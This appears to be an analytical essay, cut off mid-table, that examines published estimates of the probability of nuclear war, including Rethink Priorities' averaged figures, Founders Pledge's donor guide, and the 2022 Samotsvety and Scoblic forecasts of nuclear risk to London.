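Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) is the fifth post in a series by Rodriguez. In earlier posts, she estimated how many warheads would survive a first strike and how many people the war and the famine after it would kill. In the fifth, she collected yearly probabilities for any nuclear war and for one between the United States and Russia, and took the simple average of each set. Two of her inputs are unpublished 2018 forecasts by Good Judgment Inc., which pays superforecasters to make forecasts for clients.

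| Input | Original figure | Any nuclear war, per year | US–Russia war, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | One war in 74 years | 1.4% | |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 30% by 2100 | 0.39% | |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 | 20% in 10 years | 2.21% | |
| Superforecasters, attack by a state | 1% by January 2021 | 0.40% | |
| Barrett and colleagues' model | Median result | | 0.9% |
| PS21 poll, 2015 | 4.72% in 20 years | | 0.24% |
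| Superforecasters, attack that kills someone in Russia | 3% of the 1% above | | 0.01% |
| Simple average | | 1.1% | 0.38% |

The arithmetic is correct. The first four figures add up to 4.40%, and the last three to 1.15%. Rodriguez called the results "deceptively precise" and wrote in her notes that formal Bayesian updating would have been better, but she did not have time for it.

Her estimate also depends heavily on several assumptions in her notes. She applied the Oxford figure, which is for wars that kill at least a million people, to any nuclear war because she thought one was very unlikely to kill fewer. But the bombs of 1945 killed far fewer than a million, so the only war in her base rate would not have met that threshold. She used Barrett and colleagues' figure, which covers only false alarms, because she expected most of the risk between the two countries to come from accidents.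 She cited nobody for this, and Posen and Acton have spent much of their careers studying how a conventional war could escalate into a nuclear one.

Other assumptions matter less. PS21 gave the period of its poll as 20 years in one place and 25 in another, and Rodriguez chose 20. Using 25 would lower the poll's input from 0.24% to 0.19% and barely change the average. She also described 4.72% as the experts' median answer, but it is probably a mean, since few people answer in hundredths of a percent.

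After publication, a superforecaster warned in the comments that the Good Judgment figures looked wrong, but a confidentiality agreement prevented them from saying why. Rodriguez recalculated the forecast from the original data and found that the chance of an attack by a state was 1%, not 2%. Her average for any nuclear war fell only from 1.17% to 1.1%, because larger estimates make up most of it.

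The two averages also imply that about 35% of nuclear wars would be between the United States and Russia, but the superforecasters, the only group in her data who estimated both events, thought just 3% of nuclear attacks by states would kill anyone in Russia. The superforecasters also gave all attacks by states a lower yearly probability (0.40%) than Barrett and colleagues gave to false alarms between two countries (0.9%). At least one of these figures must be wrong, and averaging them does not show which.

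### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Some readers asked why Rethink Priorities had used a simple average, or arithmetic mean, at all. One of them recommended the geometric mean of odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. To pool n estimates, one multiplies their odds and takes the nth root:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The pooled probability is then G/(1 + G).

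For a US–Russia war, the odds are about 0.00908, 0.00241 and 0.00010. Their product is 2.19 × 10⁻⁹, whose cube root is 0.0013, so the pooled probability is 0.13% instead of 0.38%. The estimate for any nuclear war falls by a much smaller proportion, from 1.1% to 0.84%, because its four inputs are closer together.

The superforecasters' 0.01% accounts for most of the difference between the two means. Without it, the arithmetic mean would be 0.57% and the geometric mean 0.47%. If they had said 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would still be 0.38%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.06%. An estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates were. Rounding also affects the geometric mean, which is 0.14% with the unrounded forecast of 0.012%.

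The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because it depends mostly on the highest input. Barrett and colleagues' median of 0.9% makes up almost four-fifths of the total for a US–Russia war. If Rodriguez had used their mean of 2% instead, her estimate would have been 0.75%, twice as high.

Each rule suits a different situation. The reader who recommended the geometric mean said that it has worked better in practice for pooling forecasts. Evidence that doubles everyone's odds also doubles the geometric mean of those odds, so it makes no difference whether forecasters learn of it before or after pooling. The arithmetic mean is correct for someone who thinks one of the estimates is right but has no idea which. It is also safer for calculating expected deaths, because one very low estimate can't cancel a high one.

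Both rules assume that the estimates answer the same question, and Rodriguez's do not.

### Can anyone average different events?

An average of probabilities for different events is not the probability of any one of them. Lugar's 2.21% is too high for an attack by a state because it includes terrorism, and the Oxford conference's 0.39% is too low because it leaves out wars that kill fewer than a million people. Averaging them can still give a reasonable answer if the errors happen to offset each other.

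A better method is to choose one event, such as nuclear use by a state, and adjust every input to fit it. Without terrorism, Lugar's figure might be about 0.7%. If half of all nuclear wars would kill a million people, the Oxford figure rises to 0.78%. The base rate and the superforecasters' figure need no change, and the new average is 0.8%. Rodriguez's errors partly cancelled out, but nobody could have known that without making the adjustments. Rodriguez skipped this step, where specialists on terrorism and nuclear targeting could have helped most.

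Rodriguez's inputs also cover different periods: the years since 1945, the decade after 2005, about two and a half years from 2018, and the rest of the century. Averaging them makes sense only if the yearly risk is roughly constant, but she acknowledged that the superforecasters had a particular political situation in mind. The ten years covered by Lugar's survey had already passed without a nuclear attack when she used it. She mentioned this but gave his figure, the highest of the four, full weight. Leaving it out would have lowered the average to 0.73%.

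Together, these changes produce estimates for any nuclear war that range from about 0.7% to 1.1%, a small range compared with the disagreement among the experts in the 2024 survey. The estimate for a US–Russia war is much less robust and could be 0.13% or 0.75%, depending on choices that Rodriguez made in a sentence or a footnote.

### A naval writer finds mistakes

Rodriguez's (2019) post *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* estimated that 990 to 1,500 American warheads would survive a Russian first strike, and that 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American one. In 2022 "bean", a naval history blogger who had worked for a defence contractor for five years, reviewed the post in *EA on nuclear war and expertise* and found errors that almost any specialist would have caught.

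Rodriguez wrote that a plastic coating on American submarines scatters radar, but the coating protects them from sonar. She assumed that nearly all the submarines' warheads would survive, but each operational submarine spends about a third of its time in port between patrols, and a surprise attack would hit the two submarine bases first. She wrote that strategic bombers were based on aircraft carriers, where the US Navy has had none since the 1960s. She also expected early warning to give bomber pilots time to take off, but Bean pointed out that the United States stopped keeping bombers on alert when the Soviet Union fell. Crews would need an hour or more to load the weapons and receive their orders, but a warhead could arrive in 15 minutes.

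Bean also objected to a 2001 source on the readiness of Russian submarines, because Russia's strategic forces were then at their poorest. The broader complaint was that mistakes of this kind give specialists a reason to dismiss everything else in the research. (Bean thought the research on nuclear winter had worse problems, in its estimates of soot.)

Someone who had helped review the series at Rethink Priorities replied that many experts had given feedback and none had refused to take the work seriously. The reviewer accepted that the details were important but did not think they weakened the conclusions much. The reviewer added that researchers often lacked time to check every detail, and that Rethink Priorities now gave its staff more time to build expertise. Bean then softened the claim to say that specialists "might not" take such work seriously.

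The reviewer also said that Rethink Priorities was happy to correct its posts. The sentences about radar and aircraft carriers were still there in October 2026. Rethink Priorities lists only one correction, made in July 2019, of an arithmetical mistake about missile defence that had raised the upper estimate for American warheads from 1,500 to 1,660.

### Which mistakes could change a result

None of bean's corrections affects the 1.1% or the 0.38%, because Rodriguez didn't use the number of surviving warheads to calculate either figure. The corrections could change her estimate of how much damage a retaliating country could do.

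Her own figures are enough to work out the effect for the United States. She wrote that basically all the submarine warheads would survive, but her lower total leaves room for only about 755 of the 945, so she apparently allowed for losing a fifth. The last column below assumes a surprise attack that destroys every bomber in the United States and the third of submarines that are in port.

| American warheads | Deployed | Survivors, Rodriguez | Survivors, with bean's corrections |
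|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 945 | 755–945 | 630 |
| Bombers | 300 | 180–300 | 0 |
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 4–100 | 4–100 |
| Weapons in Europe | 150 | 51–100 | 51–100 |
| Total, with up to 15% of losses prevented by missile defence | 1,795 | 990–1,500 | 690–980 |

The corrections reduce the number of surviving warheads by about a third, almost entirely because of the submarines in port and the bombers. The radar mistake doesn't change the number. Bean also noticed that the B-52 bombers and their cruise missiles had been omitted, but this doesn't change it either, because Rodriguez's total of 300 already included their weapons. The several hundred warheads left would still be enough for what she called a massive second strike, so the reviewer was right about the main conclusion.

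The Russian estimate is more fragile. Of the 450 warheads at its lower end, 280 are on bombers. Bean knew less about Russian forces and did not say how ready their bombers are. If they are as unprepared as American ones, the lower estimate falls to about 170. Replacing the outdated submarine source could raise it again. Rodriguez allowed for as few as 10% of Russian submarine warheads surviving, the same percentage as the readiness figure she quoted from the 2001 report. If half survived, the lower estimate would rise to about 340. Another commenter thought Russian submarines were more vulnerable than bean had implied, because they have less room to hide and American attack submarines can follow them. Rodriguez's wide range for submarines was therefore sensible, even if her source was poor.

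Her most important omission is that the share of weapons that survive depends on warning. Her original figures are roughly right if a crisis gives both countries a few days to send submarines to sea and prepare their bombers, but much too high if there is no warning. A fixed survival rate for each type of weapon leaves out both this difference and the crisis pressures that Schelling and Posen described.

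These problems remained even though Rodriguez had guidance from specialists, including Seth Baum, who helped build the false-alarm model, and Matthew Gentzel, who later joined Longview; she thanked both for their help with the series. Bean's criticisms suggest that Rodriguez also needed someone who knew how crews operate bombers and submarines to read the text line by line.

### Founders Pledge starts from uncertainty

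Ruhl studied Cold War strategy on limited nuclear war at Cambridge before joining Founders Pledge. For its guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023), he interviewed specialists, including scientists on both sides of the dispute over nuclear winter, and asked others to comment on drafts. James Acton, Jeffrey Lewis, Ankit Panda and Carl Robichaud were among those who reviewed an earlier version of the guide's central argument. The guide opens with reviews by James Scouras and Gentzel.

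In an appendix to *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Ruhl (2023) estimates the annual probability of nuclear war at 0.986%. He took Rodriguez's four inputs for any nuclear war, updated the base rate, added Hellman's 1% and a Metaculus forecast of a deliberate detonation, and pooled all six with the geometric mean of odds. Without the Metaculus forecast, the result is about 0.85%, so that forecast, made during the war in Ukraine, was apparently around 2% a year.

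Ruhl's result only weakly confirms Rodriguez's 1.1%, because four of the six inputs are the same. Hellman's estimate also relies on the decades without nuclear war, so the pooled estimate counts much of the same history twice. Despite the specialists' involvement, the inputs still estimate the probability of different events. Ruhl acknowledged this, describing the simple average in his appendix as combining "several incommensurate estimates of different kinds of events". He expected the Oxford figure to be slightly too low and the Metaculus figure slightly too high, but he did not adjust either.

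Unlike Rodriguez, Ruhl hardly needed the number, because he estimated the cost of saving a life using separate Metaculus forecasts of wars that kill more than a tenth of humanity. He also assumed that doubling the $32.1 million that donors gave in 2021 would cut the risk by 1%. He wrote that the whole estimate depends on this 1%, which he called "highly subjective," and he offered the estimate only as a first draft.

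Ruhl mainly argues that donors don't know how likely nuclear war is, how bad it would be, or which policies reduce the danger. They may not even know whether a policy helps or harms. Disarmament, for instance, could lead states to aim their few remaining weapons at cities. He concludes that donors should stop trying to estimate the absolute value of each grant and instead look for what he calls impact multipliers, features of the world that make one grant better than another.

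The size of a war is one of these. If a terrorist attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war a billion, preventing the war is 10,000 times as valuable, other things, including probability, being equal. If the terrorist attack were 1,000 times as likely, preventing the war would be only ten times as valuable. Ruhl's method therefore still needs probabilities, though less precise ones than Rodriguez's.

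Political influence is another multiplier. Ruhl estimated that foundations spent $5 million to $10 million on the work that helped lead to Lugar's 1991 law, and that the US government then spent over $5 billion under it. Assuming the foundations spent $10 million and deserve 10% of the credit, he calculated that each dollar they spent led to $50 of public spending. The 10% is a guess, and the law is an unusually successful example.

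Ruhl differs most from other nuclear donors in recommending what he calls "right of boom" work, which addresses what happens after the first nuclear detonation. It includes keeping a war limited, ending it and protecting civilians. Ruhl searched a database of grants and found that at most one-thirtieth of the money went to such work. He thought donors had neglected it partly for ideological reasons, and that this neglect left the best opportunities still available. His first choice for new funding was a project on deterrence among the United States, Russia and China, costing $1 million to $10 million a year.

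A reader of Founders Pledge's guide questioned whether such work is neglected. The reader argued that if there is a 0.1% yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war, and governments would then spend $1 trillion on the response, expected spending after a detonation is $1 billion a year, compared with about $30 million on prevention. Ruhl replied that a war could escalate faster than anyone could spend the money, and that hotlines and new food technologies have to exist beforehand. The reader agreed that early spending is more effective, but thought that even if early spending were 30 times as effective, the two kinds of work would be about equally neglected. Another commenter put the factor in the thousands, since no amount of money can install a hotline between two countries already at nuclear war. Ruhl's side has the better argument on hotlines and war plans, but its case is weaker on rebuilding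 and relief, where later money could still do a great deal.

### What the reviewers changed

The two published reviews contain no objections. Scouras praised the attention to large wars and to what happens after deterrence fails, and agreed that three-way deterrence is the hardest problem in nuclear strategy. Gentzel called the guide one of the most comprehensive he had seen. He suggested only that future work address how to train people who understand the whole problem and can judge policies with a mixed record. Neither review mentions the probability appendix, although Scouras had edited a book about how hard such estimates are. Gentzel, though described as "external", worked for another funder in effective altruism.

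The footnotes are better evidence of what specialists contributed. Ruhl credits Gentzel with pointing out that governments deliberately shape how dangerous their nuclear forces appear, which makes the risk harder to estimate. Gentzel also suggested several reasons why a third major nuclear power might sometimes make war less likely. Andrew Reddie, a specialist on wargames, pointed out that the social consequences of a dirty bomb could be much larger than its death toll. Scouras supplied the example of RYaN, a 1980s Soviet programme that tried to predict a surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in Western blood banks. Acton told Ruhl that even one-thirtieth was probably too high an estimate of the funding for work after a first detonation.

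Most of these contributions made the text more accurate or more cautious, and Acton's contribution strengthened its main recommendation. None concerns the inputs to the 0.986% figure or how Ruhl combined them.

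## The 2022 forecast for London and a nuclear specialist's reply

A year before Founders Pledge published its guide, a nuclear specialist reviewed each number in another forecast of nuclear war. Russia had invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and three days later President Putin had raised the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces. Many effective altruists wondered whether to leave large cities.

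The forecasting group Samotsvety had won the first two seasons of the CSET-Foretell tournament. Between 6 and 10 March, Samotsvety (2022) asked eight forecasters, five of them its own members, to estimate the chance that a Londoner would die in a nuclear explosion within the next month. The group chose London because it seemed a likely target and many effective altruists live there.

### Four steps from Ukraine to London

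Nobody can count past nuclear attacks on London, so the forecasters multiplied conditional probabilities along a chain of steps, as Hellman had done for a crisis over Cuba. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. The chance of getting out of London, for example, is the chance in a world where Russia and NATO have already used nuclear weapons and London is about to be next. The pooled estimates were:

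- A nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO kills at least one person within the month: 0.067%.
- A nuclear weapon then hits central London: 18%.
- A well-informed person fails to leave beforehand: 25%.
- The explosion kills someone who is still there: 78%.

The product is about 0.0024%, or 1 in 42,000. Samotsvety expressed this as 24 micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Someone with 50 years left to live would lose about 10 hours of life on average from this risk. The group thought that for most people the lost work and trouble of leaving London would outweigh this loss, so it did not recommend leaving.

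The eight forecasters' estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts, a difference of six orders of magnitude. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest, which left a range of 7 to 61, and pooled the rest with the geometric mean of odds. Including the extremes would have lowered the result from 24 to 3.1. James Acton, whom Scoblic quotes, said at the time that he could not estimate even the order of magnitude of the probability of nuclear use. The full range supports his view, although six of the eight estimates were within a factor of nine of each other.

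Estimating the first step required little knowledge of Russia or nuclear weapons. Nuño Sempere, a member of the group, published his own model, which applies Laplace's rule to the years since 1953 and gives a probability of 1 in 71 a year, or 0.12% a month. He halved the monthly figure because the rule "tends to overestimate stuff", which gave 0.059%, close to the group's 0.067%.

In the online discussion of the forecast, a reader objected that this was roughly the risk in an average month, and March 2022 was not an average month. Misha Yagudin, another member, replied that there is a limit to how far above average the risk can be. The long-run average includes the crises, so:

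risk in a crisis ≤ average risk / chance of such a crisis

Yagudin thought a reasonable forecaster would have put the chance of the situation in Ukraine becoming much worse above 10%. The risk could then be at most ten times the average. Rodriguez's inputs for a US–Russia war have a geometric mean of 0.13% a year. If that is the average, the limit is about 0.11% a month. The argument is sound, but the limit depends on the average, which the historical record barely constrains.

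Eli Lifland, who helped write the forecast, thought there was a 25% chance that it was at least ten times too low, including a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. Another commenter pointed out what this implies for the expected risk:

(0.75 × 24) + (0.20 × 240) + (0.05 × 2,400) = 186 micromorts

Lifland decided he had overstated his doubts and cut them to about 10% and 0.5%, which still roughly doubles the estimate. The expected loss should therefore have been about 20 hours of life instead of 10, because it depends on the average of the possible risks, not the most plausible one.

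### Scoblic's estimate

J. Peter Scoblic, the former Senate staff member who doubted that escalation can be controlled, published his critique at the end of March. Josh Rosenberg, who worked with the psychologist Philip Tetlock on improving forecasts, edited it. Scoblic was reluctant to give numbers, but gave them to find out where he and the forecasters disagreed.

He added an earlier step, a conventional war between Russia and NATO, which he argued would almost certainly come before a nuclear exchange. History offers some basis for estimating this step, because the two sides have often come close to fighting and nearly always avoided it. He estimated a 5% chance, within a year, of a conventional war that kills at least 100 troops, taking the middle of a range from 0% to 10%. For the chance that such a war would turn nuclear, he informally asked nuclear experts, got a wide range of answers,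 and combined them with his own judgement to reach 25%. Multiplying the two gives a 1.25% chance of a nuclear exchange per year, or about 0.10% per month.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–NATO nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| An informed person fails to leave beforehand | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
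| The explosion kills someone still there | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Chance of death within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

Scoblic's total is 370 micromorts. A good part of the gap between the specialist's estimate and the generalists' has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

The factor of 2.8 comes largely from the wording of the evacuation question. Samotsvety asked whether "informed and unbiased actors" could escape beforehand, but didn't say when they would try. Scoblic assumed that they would leave after Russia and NATO had started using nuclear weapons, when many other people would be leaving too. Samotsvety meant people who would leave earlier, guided by a list of warning signs from Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Scoblic agreed that such people would have a better chance, but wondered how many would follow the list or could stay away for months. He had also raised his figure because he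 doubted that escalation can be controlled, but this step in the chain already assumes that control has failed and depends on how fast escalation happens.

Replacing 70% with 25% lowers Scoblic's total to 132 micromorts. Samotsvety replied that this adjustment brought his estimate within the range of its own forecasters' estimates, which it found reassuring. However, 132 micromorts is still slightly above the highest individual estimate in Samotsvety's published figures.

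Even the agreement on 78% was partly luck. Scoblic first thought the question was about a single tactical weapon, which he expected to kill about 8% of people in central London. In a public simulator of nuclear explosions, he needed a one-megaton bomb to kill 78%. He accepted Samotsvety's number after the group explained that the question also covered attacks with one or more strategic weapons. If he had kept the 8%, his total would have been 38 micromorts, not far from Samotsvety's 24.

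Samotsvety and Scoblic also corrected each other on the first step. Samotsvety had called Rodriguez's 0.38% a year too high because of "new de-escalation methods" since the Cold War, and linked to an article on the Moscow–Washington hotline. Scoblic pointed out that the hotline dates from 1963. He would have raised the 0.38% to 0.65%, because most arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia had collapsed. Samotsvety answered that Scoblic should have started from the geometric mean, 0.13%, and he agreed that this would lower his estimate a bit.

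He conceded too much, because the 0.65% was his baseline for a world in which Russia had not invaded Ukraine, and he did not use it in his chain of estimates. His 1.25% is 5% times 25%, so the choice of average does not affect it.

### Would a nuclear war reach London?

The factor of 3.6 rests on nuclear doctrine. Samotsvety thought that Russia would hesitate to kill huge numbers of civilians, that leaders could stop at each stage, and that an attack on a nuclear-armed country would bring stronger retaliation. Scoblic replied that Russian doctrine provides for strikes on "administrative and political centers", and that London is therefore a military target even if Russia is reluctant to kill civilians.

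Some of his points supported a lower figure, though. He wrote that if Russia attacked Britain but wanted to keep the war limited, it might begin with military sites such as the submarine base at Faslane. He also estimated a more than 70% chance that Britain would respond to a strike on London by striking Moscow. Samotsvety took this as a reason for Russia not to strike London.

Scoblic first argued that 50% would be reasonable, because scholars have disagreed about limited nuclear war since the start of the Cold War and there is hardly any data. He then raised his estimate to 65%, because leaders would be angry and short of time, and each side would have a reason to fire before it lost its weapons. Going from 18% to 50% is a factor of 2.8, while going from 50% to 65% is only a factor of 1.3. Most of the difference on this step therefore comes from how Scoblic represented ignorance rather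 than from his knowledge of nuclear forces.

Samotsvety objected to the 50%. It listed four possible outcomes: a single accident, a nuclear war contained in Ukraine, one contained in Europe, and one that spreads further, for instance to London. Someone who knew nothing would give each 25%. Scoblic answered that the result depends on which outcomes are listed. By adding more, such as a war contained on one battlefield or in one region of Ukraine, one could make an attack on London look as unlikely as one wanted.

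He was right, but his 50% has the same weakness, because he got it by listing only two outcomes. Not knowing what would happen is no reason to prefer 50% to 25% or 10%. Samotsvety's better argument was that neither government would want to lose its capital, to which Scoblic's better reply was that governments may not be able to act on that wish.

A reader had already found a simpler mistake in Sempere's forecast. Sempere had put the chance of a hit on London at about 5%, partly because he thought defences might intercept the missile. The reader explained that London has no missile shield, that American interceptors would have to be close to the missile's flight path, and that modern warheads hardly ever fail. Sempere said he might raise his estimate to 8–10%. The group's estimate of 24 micromorts already excluded his original figure, because it was the lowest for that step and the group dropped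 the extremes.

### Measuring nuclear war in hours

Scoblic also disliked measuring the risk in lost hours of life. Ten hours a month is 20 minutes a day, and he complained that this equates nuclear war with "taking a brief nap every day". He was 95% sure that policymakers would not take a forecast in such terms seriously. If they did, he feared they might see a monthly risk of 0.067% and decide to do nothing. He also thought that lost hours leave out most of the damage. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, but their effect on American society and politics was far out of proportion to the death toll.

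A reader who had used the forecast to advise friends and relatives replied that it was not for policymakers. Friends and relatives could compare the hours of life at stake with the cost of renting a place elsewhere for a month. Micromorts work well for that decision but badly for a government's, because they describe the risk to one person. If nine million Londoners each faced 24 micromorts, the expected toll would be about 216 deaths, similar to a plane crash, but the real danger is a very small chance of losing the city.

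The fifteenfold gap between the estimates did not change the advice. By Samotsvety's method, 370 micromorts meant losing almost a week of expected life each month, which would have justified leaving for many people. But Scoblic, who lived a few blocks from the White House, was staying, and said he would happily attend a conference in London. He expected fighting between NATO and Russia to come before any nuclear exchange, so he could wait for that before leaving. Including this intermediate step was more useful than any of his probabilities, because people could watch for it. Some of Samotsvety's forecasters had started from the same step, but the published forecast did not include it.

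### Other estimates from 2022

Several other groups and individuals published estimates that year. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports the forecasts of 13 people with strong records on the site. Scoblic and the cognitive psychologist Mandel wrote an article for CNN in June. In October, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on existential risk, posted an estimate that spread widely online. Samotsvety (2022) updated its own estimate the same month. Later that autumn, *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon* gave forecasts from the Swift Centre, another forecasting group.

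| Event | Who estimated it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale US–Russia nuclear war by the end of 2022 | Metaculus, March | 0.35% |
| Russian nuclear weapon kills someone outside Russia by the end of 2022 | Metaculus, March | 2% |
| Nuclear strike on NATO cities | Scoblic and Mandel, June | 2.4% |
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year | Samotsvety, October | 16% |
| Major US–Russia nuclear war | Tegmark, October | 17% |
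| Hostile nuclear detonation in Europe by 30 April 2023 | Swift Centre, autumn | 4% |

Scoblic and Mandel multiplied a 5% chance of a conventional war by a 95% chance that Russia would then use tactical nuclear weapons and a 50% chance that the war would reach NATO's cities. In March Scoblic had used 25% for the chance of tactical nuclear use. He and Mandel chose 95% as a near-worst case and still thought the resulting risk was small.

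They also wrote that a group of forecasters had put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack on London at 0.8%. Samotsvety's *Media mentions* corrects this. The 0.8% was the yearly chance of any fatal nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, and the implied chance of an attack on London was about 0.14%. Samotsvety made a worse mistake in October, when it reported Scoblic's 5% as the chance of a nuclear exchange within a month. His 5% was the chance of a conventional war within a year, and his monthly figure for a nuclear exchange was about fifty times lower.

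By then Russia was losing ground, had begun to mobilise reservists and had announced the annexation of Ukrainian territory. Samotsvety put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month at 5.3%. If that happened, it gave a 2.5% chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine in the following month and, if it spread, a 14% chance that a weapon would hit London within a month after that. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 0.02% chance of a strike on London, compared with 0.012% in the March forecast. The group advised leaving London if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon.

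The individual forecasts still varied widely. Seven people gave answers from 0.5% to 42% for nuclear use in Ukraine within a year, and from 0.2% to 99.85% for a strike on London within a month of a nuclear war reaching NATO. Their pooled answers were also inconsistent. When Samotsvety asked directly for the probability of a strike on London in October, the pooled answer was 0.066%, three times the result of multiplying the probabilities of the steps. It should have been lower, because it covered only October, while the steps allowed up to three months. Sempere thought a threefold difference was normal for such unlikely events and trusted the multiplied estimate more.

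A former senior American official had told him there was a 20% chance of Russian nuclear use by the end of the year. He had thought this too high, but by October he considered it reasonable and wished he had deferred to the official more.

Tegmark also multiplied probabilities to get his estimate. He gave a 30% chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, an 80% chance that NATO would then attack Russian forces with conventional weapons, and a 70% chance that this would escalate to all-out nuclear war. To get the 30%, he argued that neither side would accept defeat, so the war had to end in either a compromise or nuclear use, and he thought a compromise was twice as likely.

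Tegmark's figure for nuclear use is about twice Samotsvety's 16%, but the two forecasts differ more on escalation. He gave a 56% chance that nuclear use in Ukraine would lead to all-out war (80% × 70%), while Samotsvety gave a 9.6% chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine at all within a year. As with Scoblic, the main disagreement was about whether escalation can be controlled, and Tegmark, who is not a nuclear specialist, was the more pessimistic. His argument also leaves out the possibility of a long war with neither compromise nor nuclear use, which is what happened over the next four years.

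Not all nuclear specialists thought the danger was high. Samotsvety had attributed Scoblic's higher figure partly to experts being generally more pessimistic, but Lewis and Stein (2022), in *Another Crazy Train*, complained that reports of a Russian nuclear convoy heading for Ukraine had grossly exaggerated the risk. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, also from October 2022, rejected the numbers altogether and called 16.8%, the exact product of Tegmark's steps, "overly precise". It argued that outsiders will tend to overestimate the danger because they see the public threats but not the private efforts to calm a crisis.

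### The American estimate for Kherson

American officials had some information that outsiders lacked, and they were more worried. In late September 2022, they estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if 30,000 of its troops were surrounded in Kherson, according to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, which describes Woodward's book *War*. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, read the estimate "with dread".

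The number has since circulated without its condition. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quotes Woodward himself saying that the White House saw a 50% chance of nuclear use, up from 5% and then 10%. *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn, 2026) gives the assessment as "fifty percent or higher".

The 50% estimate applies only if Ukraine trapped the Russian troops. If the chance of that was one in four, it adds 12.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is close to Samotsvety's 16% for the whole year. That would also fit what officials said at the time. KSL's *US believes it's unlikely Putin will use a nuclear weapon* reports that they thought the danger was perhaps the highest since the invasion, but that nuclear use was still not probable.

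The intelligence was also less solid than a figure of 50% suggests. In November 2022, Bertrand, Lillis and Cohen reported on a separate assessment that Russian military officers had discussed when they might use a tactical nuclear weapon. People who had read the assessment said it was not high-confidence, and officials had seen no sign that Putin had decided to use such a weapon. Bugos (2022), in *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says*, adds that officials disagreed about what the discussions meant.

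The US government prepared for a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine anyway. In ABC 17 News' *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*, a senior official says the fear rested partly on "some information that we picked up". According to Egypt Independent, officials met repeatedly to plan a response but were not certain they would notice Russia moving a tactical weapon into place. The lack of visible Russian preparations was therefore weaker evidence of safety than many outside analysts assumed.

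### Why the outcome settles so little

Russia withdrew from Kherson in November 2022 without using a nuclear weapon, and specialists still disagree about why it did not use one. Kühn (2025), in *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, compared the main theories of why states do not use nuclear weapons, including deterrence and the nuclear taboo, and found that without verifiable evidence, each can explain the outcome to some degree.

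The warning may have changed what happened. Interfax-Ukraine's *USA forces AFU to allow 30,000-strong Russian group to quietly retreat* (2025) reports Woodward's claim that the United States made Ukraine let the Russian troops leave Kherson without attacking them. If this is true, American officials believed the 50% estimate and acted to prevent the condition it depended on. The result would then have been the same whether the estimate was accurate or badly exaggerated.

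Even without any such effect, the outcome is weak evidence about most of the forecasts. If someone in October 2022 thought Tegmark's 17% and Samotsvety's 1.6% for nuclear conflict beyond Ukraine were equally likely to be right, the absence of such a conflict should have lowered their confidence in Tegmark's figure only from 50% to 46%. The outcome is almost no evidence about the March forecasts. Samotsvety's chain implies a 0.012% chance of a strike on London within the month, and Scoblic's implies 0.068%. It would take about a century of equally dangerous months without a strike to favour Samotsvety's estimate over Scoblic's by two to one.

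The blogger thezvi, who made his own estimate in 2022, also concluded in *Ukraine Post #8* that one can look back and judge the reasoning, but that saying "I was right" is meaningless. Bets can at least rule out extreme views. When a reader guessed that Samotsvety's forecast was ten to a hundred times too low, members of the group offered to bet $15,000 against $1,000 that there would be no nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia within a month. The reader would get the money first and repay it with interest if there was no exchange. The reader replied that a factor of a hundred had only been an upper limit.

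Estimates of the early steps are easier to test than estimates of the whole chain. Forecasters can build a track record on whether Russian and NATO troops will clash, or whether Russia will test a nuclear weapon, because similar questions come up every year. They can't do this for what happens after a first nuclear strike, which is where Samotsvety, Scoblic and Tegmark disagreed most.

The same problem returned in 2026. Meduza's *Kremlin sources tell Bloomberg that Putin is preparing to escalate the war* (2026) reported in August that a growing number of Russian officials believed escalation could eventually mean using a tactical nuclear weapon. In October, Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) argued that Putin does not want a nuclear war and is making threats to coerce his opponents. A government could let such reports reach the press whether it was bluffing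 or seriously considering nuclear use.

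## Whether nuclear expertise makes forecasts better

Scoblic's estimate for London was fifteen times higher than Samotsvety's, but a comparison of one specialist with eight forecasters can't show whether expertise caused the difference. A larger survey can show whether specialists give different probabilities from other people, but not whether theirs are more accurate. To judge accuracy, researchers need forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

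### Twelve hypothetical crises

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment held three one-day workshops on how a crisis could turn into a nuclear war. The United States faced North Korea in the first, Russia in the second and China in the third. Thirty-six people took part, including nuclear specialists, country specialists, skilled forecasters and a few psychologists and scientists. Each group considered four crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. In one, the United States announces that it will station nuclear warheads in South Korea. North Korea later fires at allied aircraft during an exercise, the allies destroy the missile battery responsible, and North Korea attacks the air base where the warheads would be stored.

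Participants estimated how likely each crisis was to cross a series of thresholds.

| Threshold | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The initial crisis, with 25 deaths |
| 1 | Another 100 people have died |
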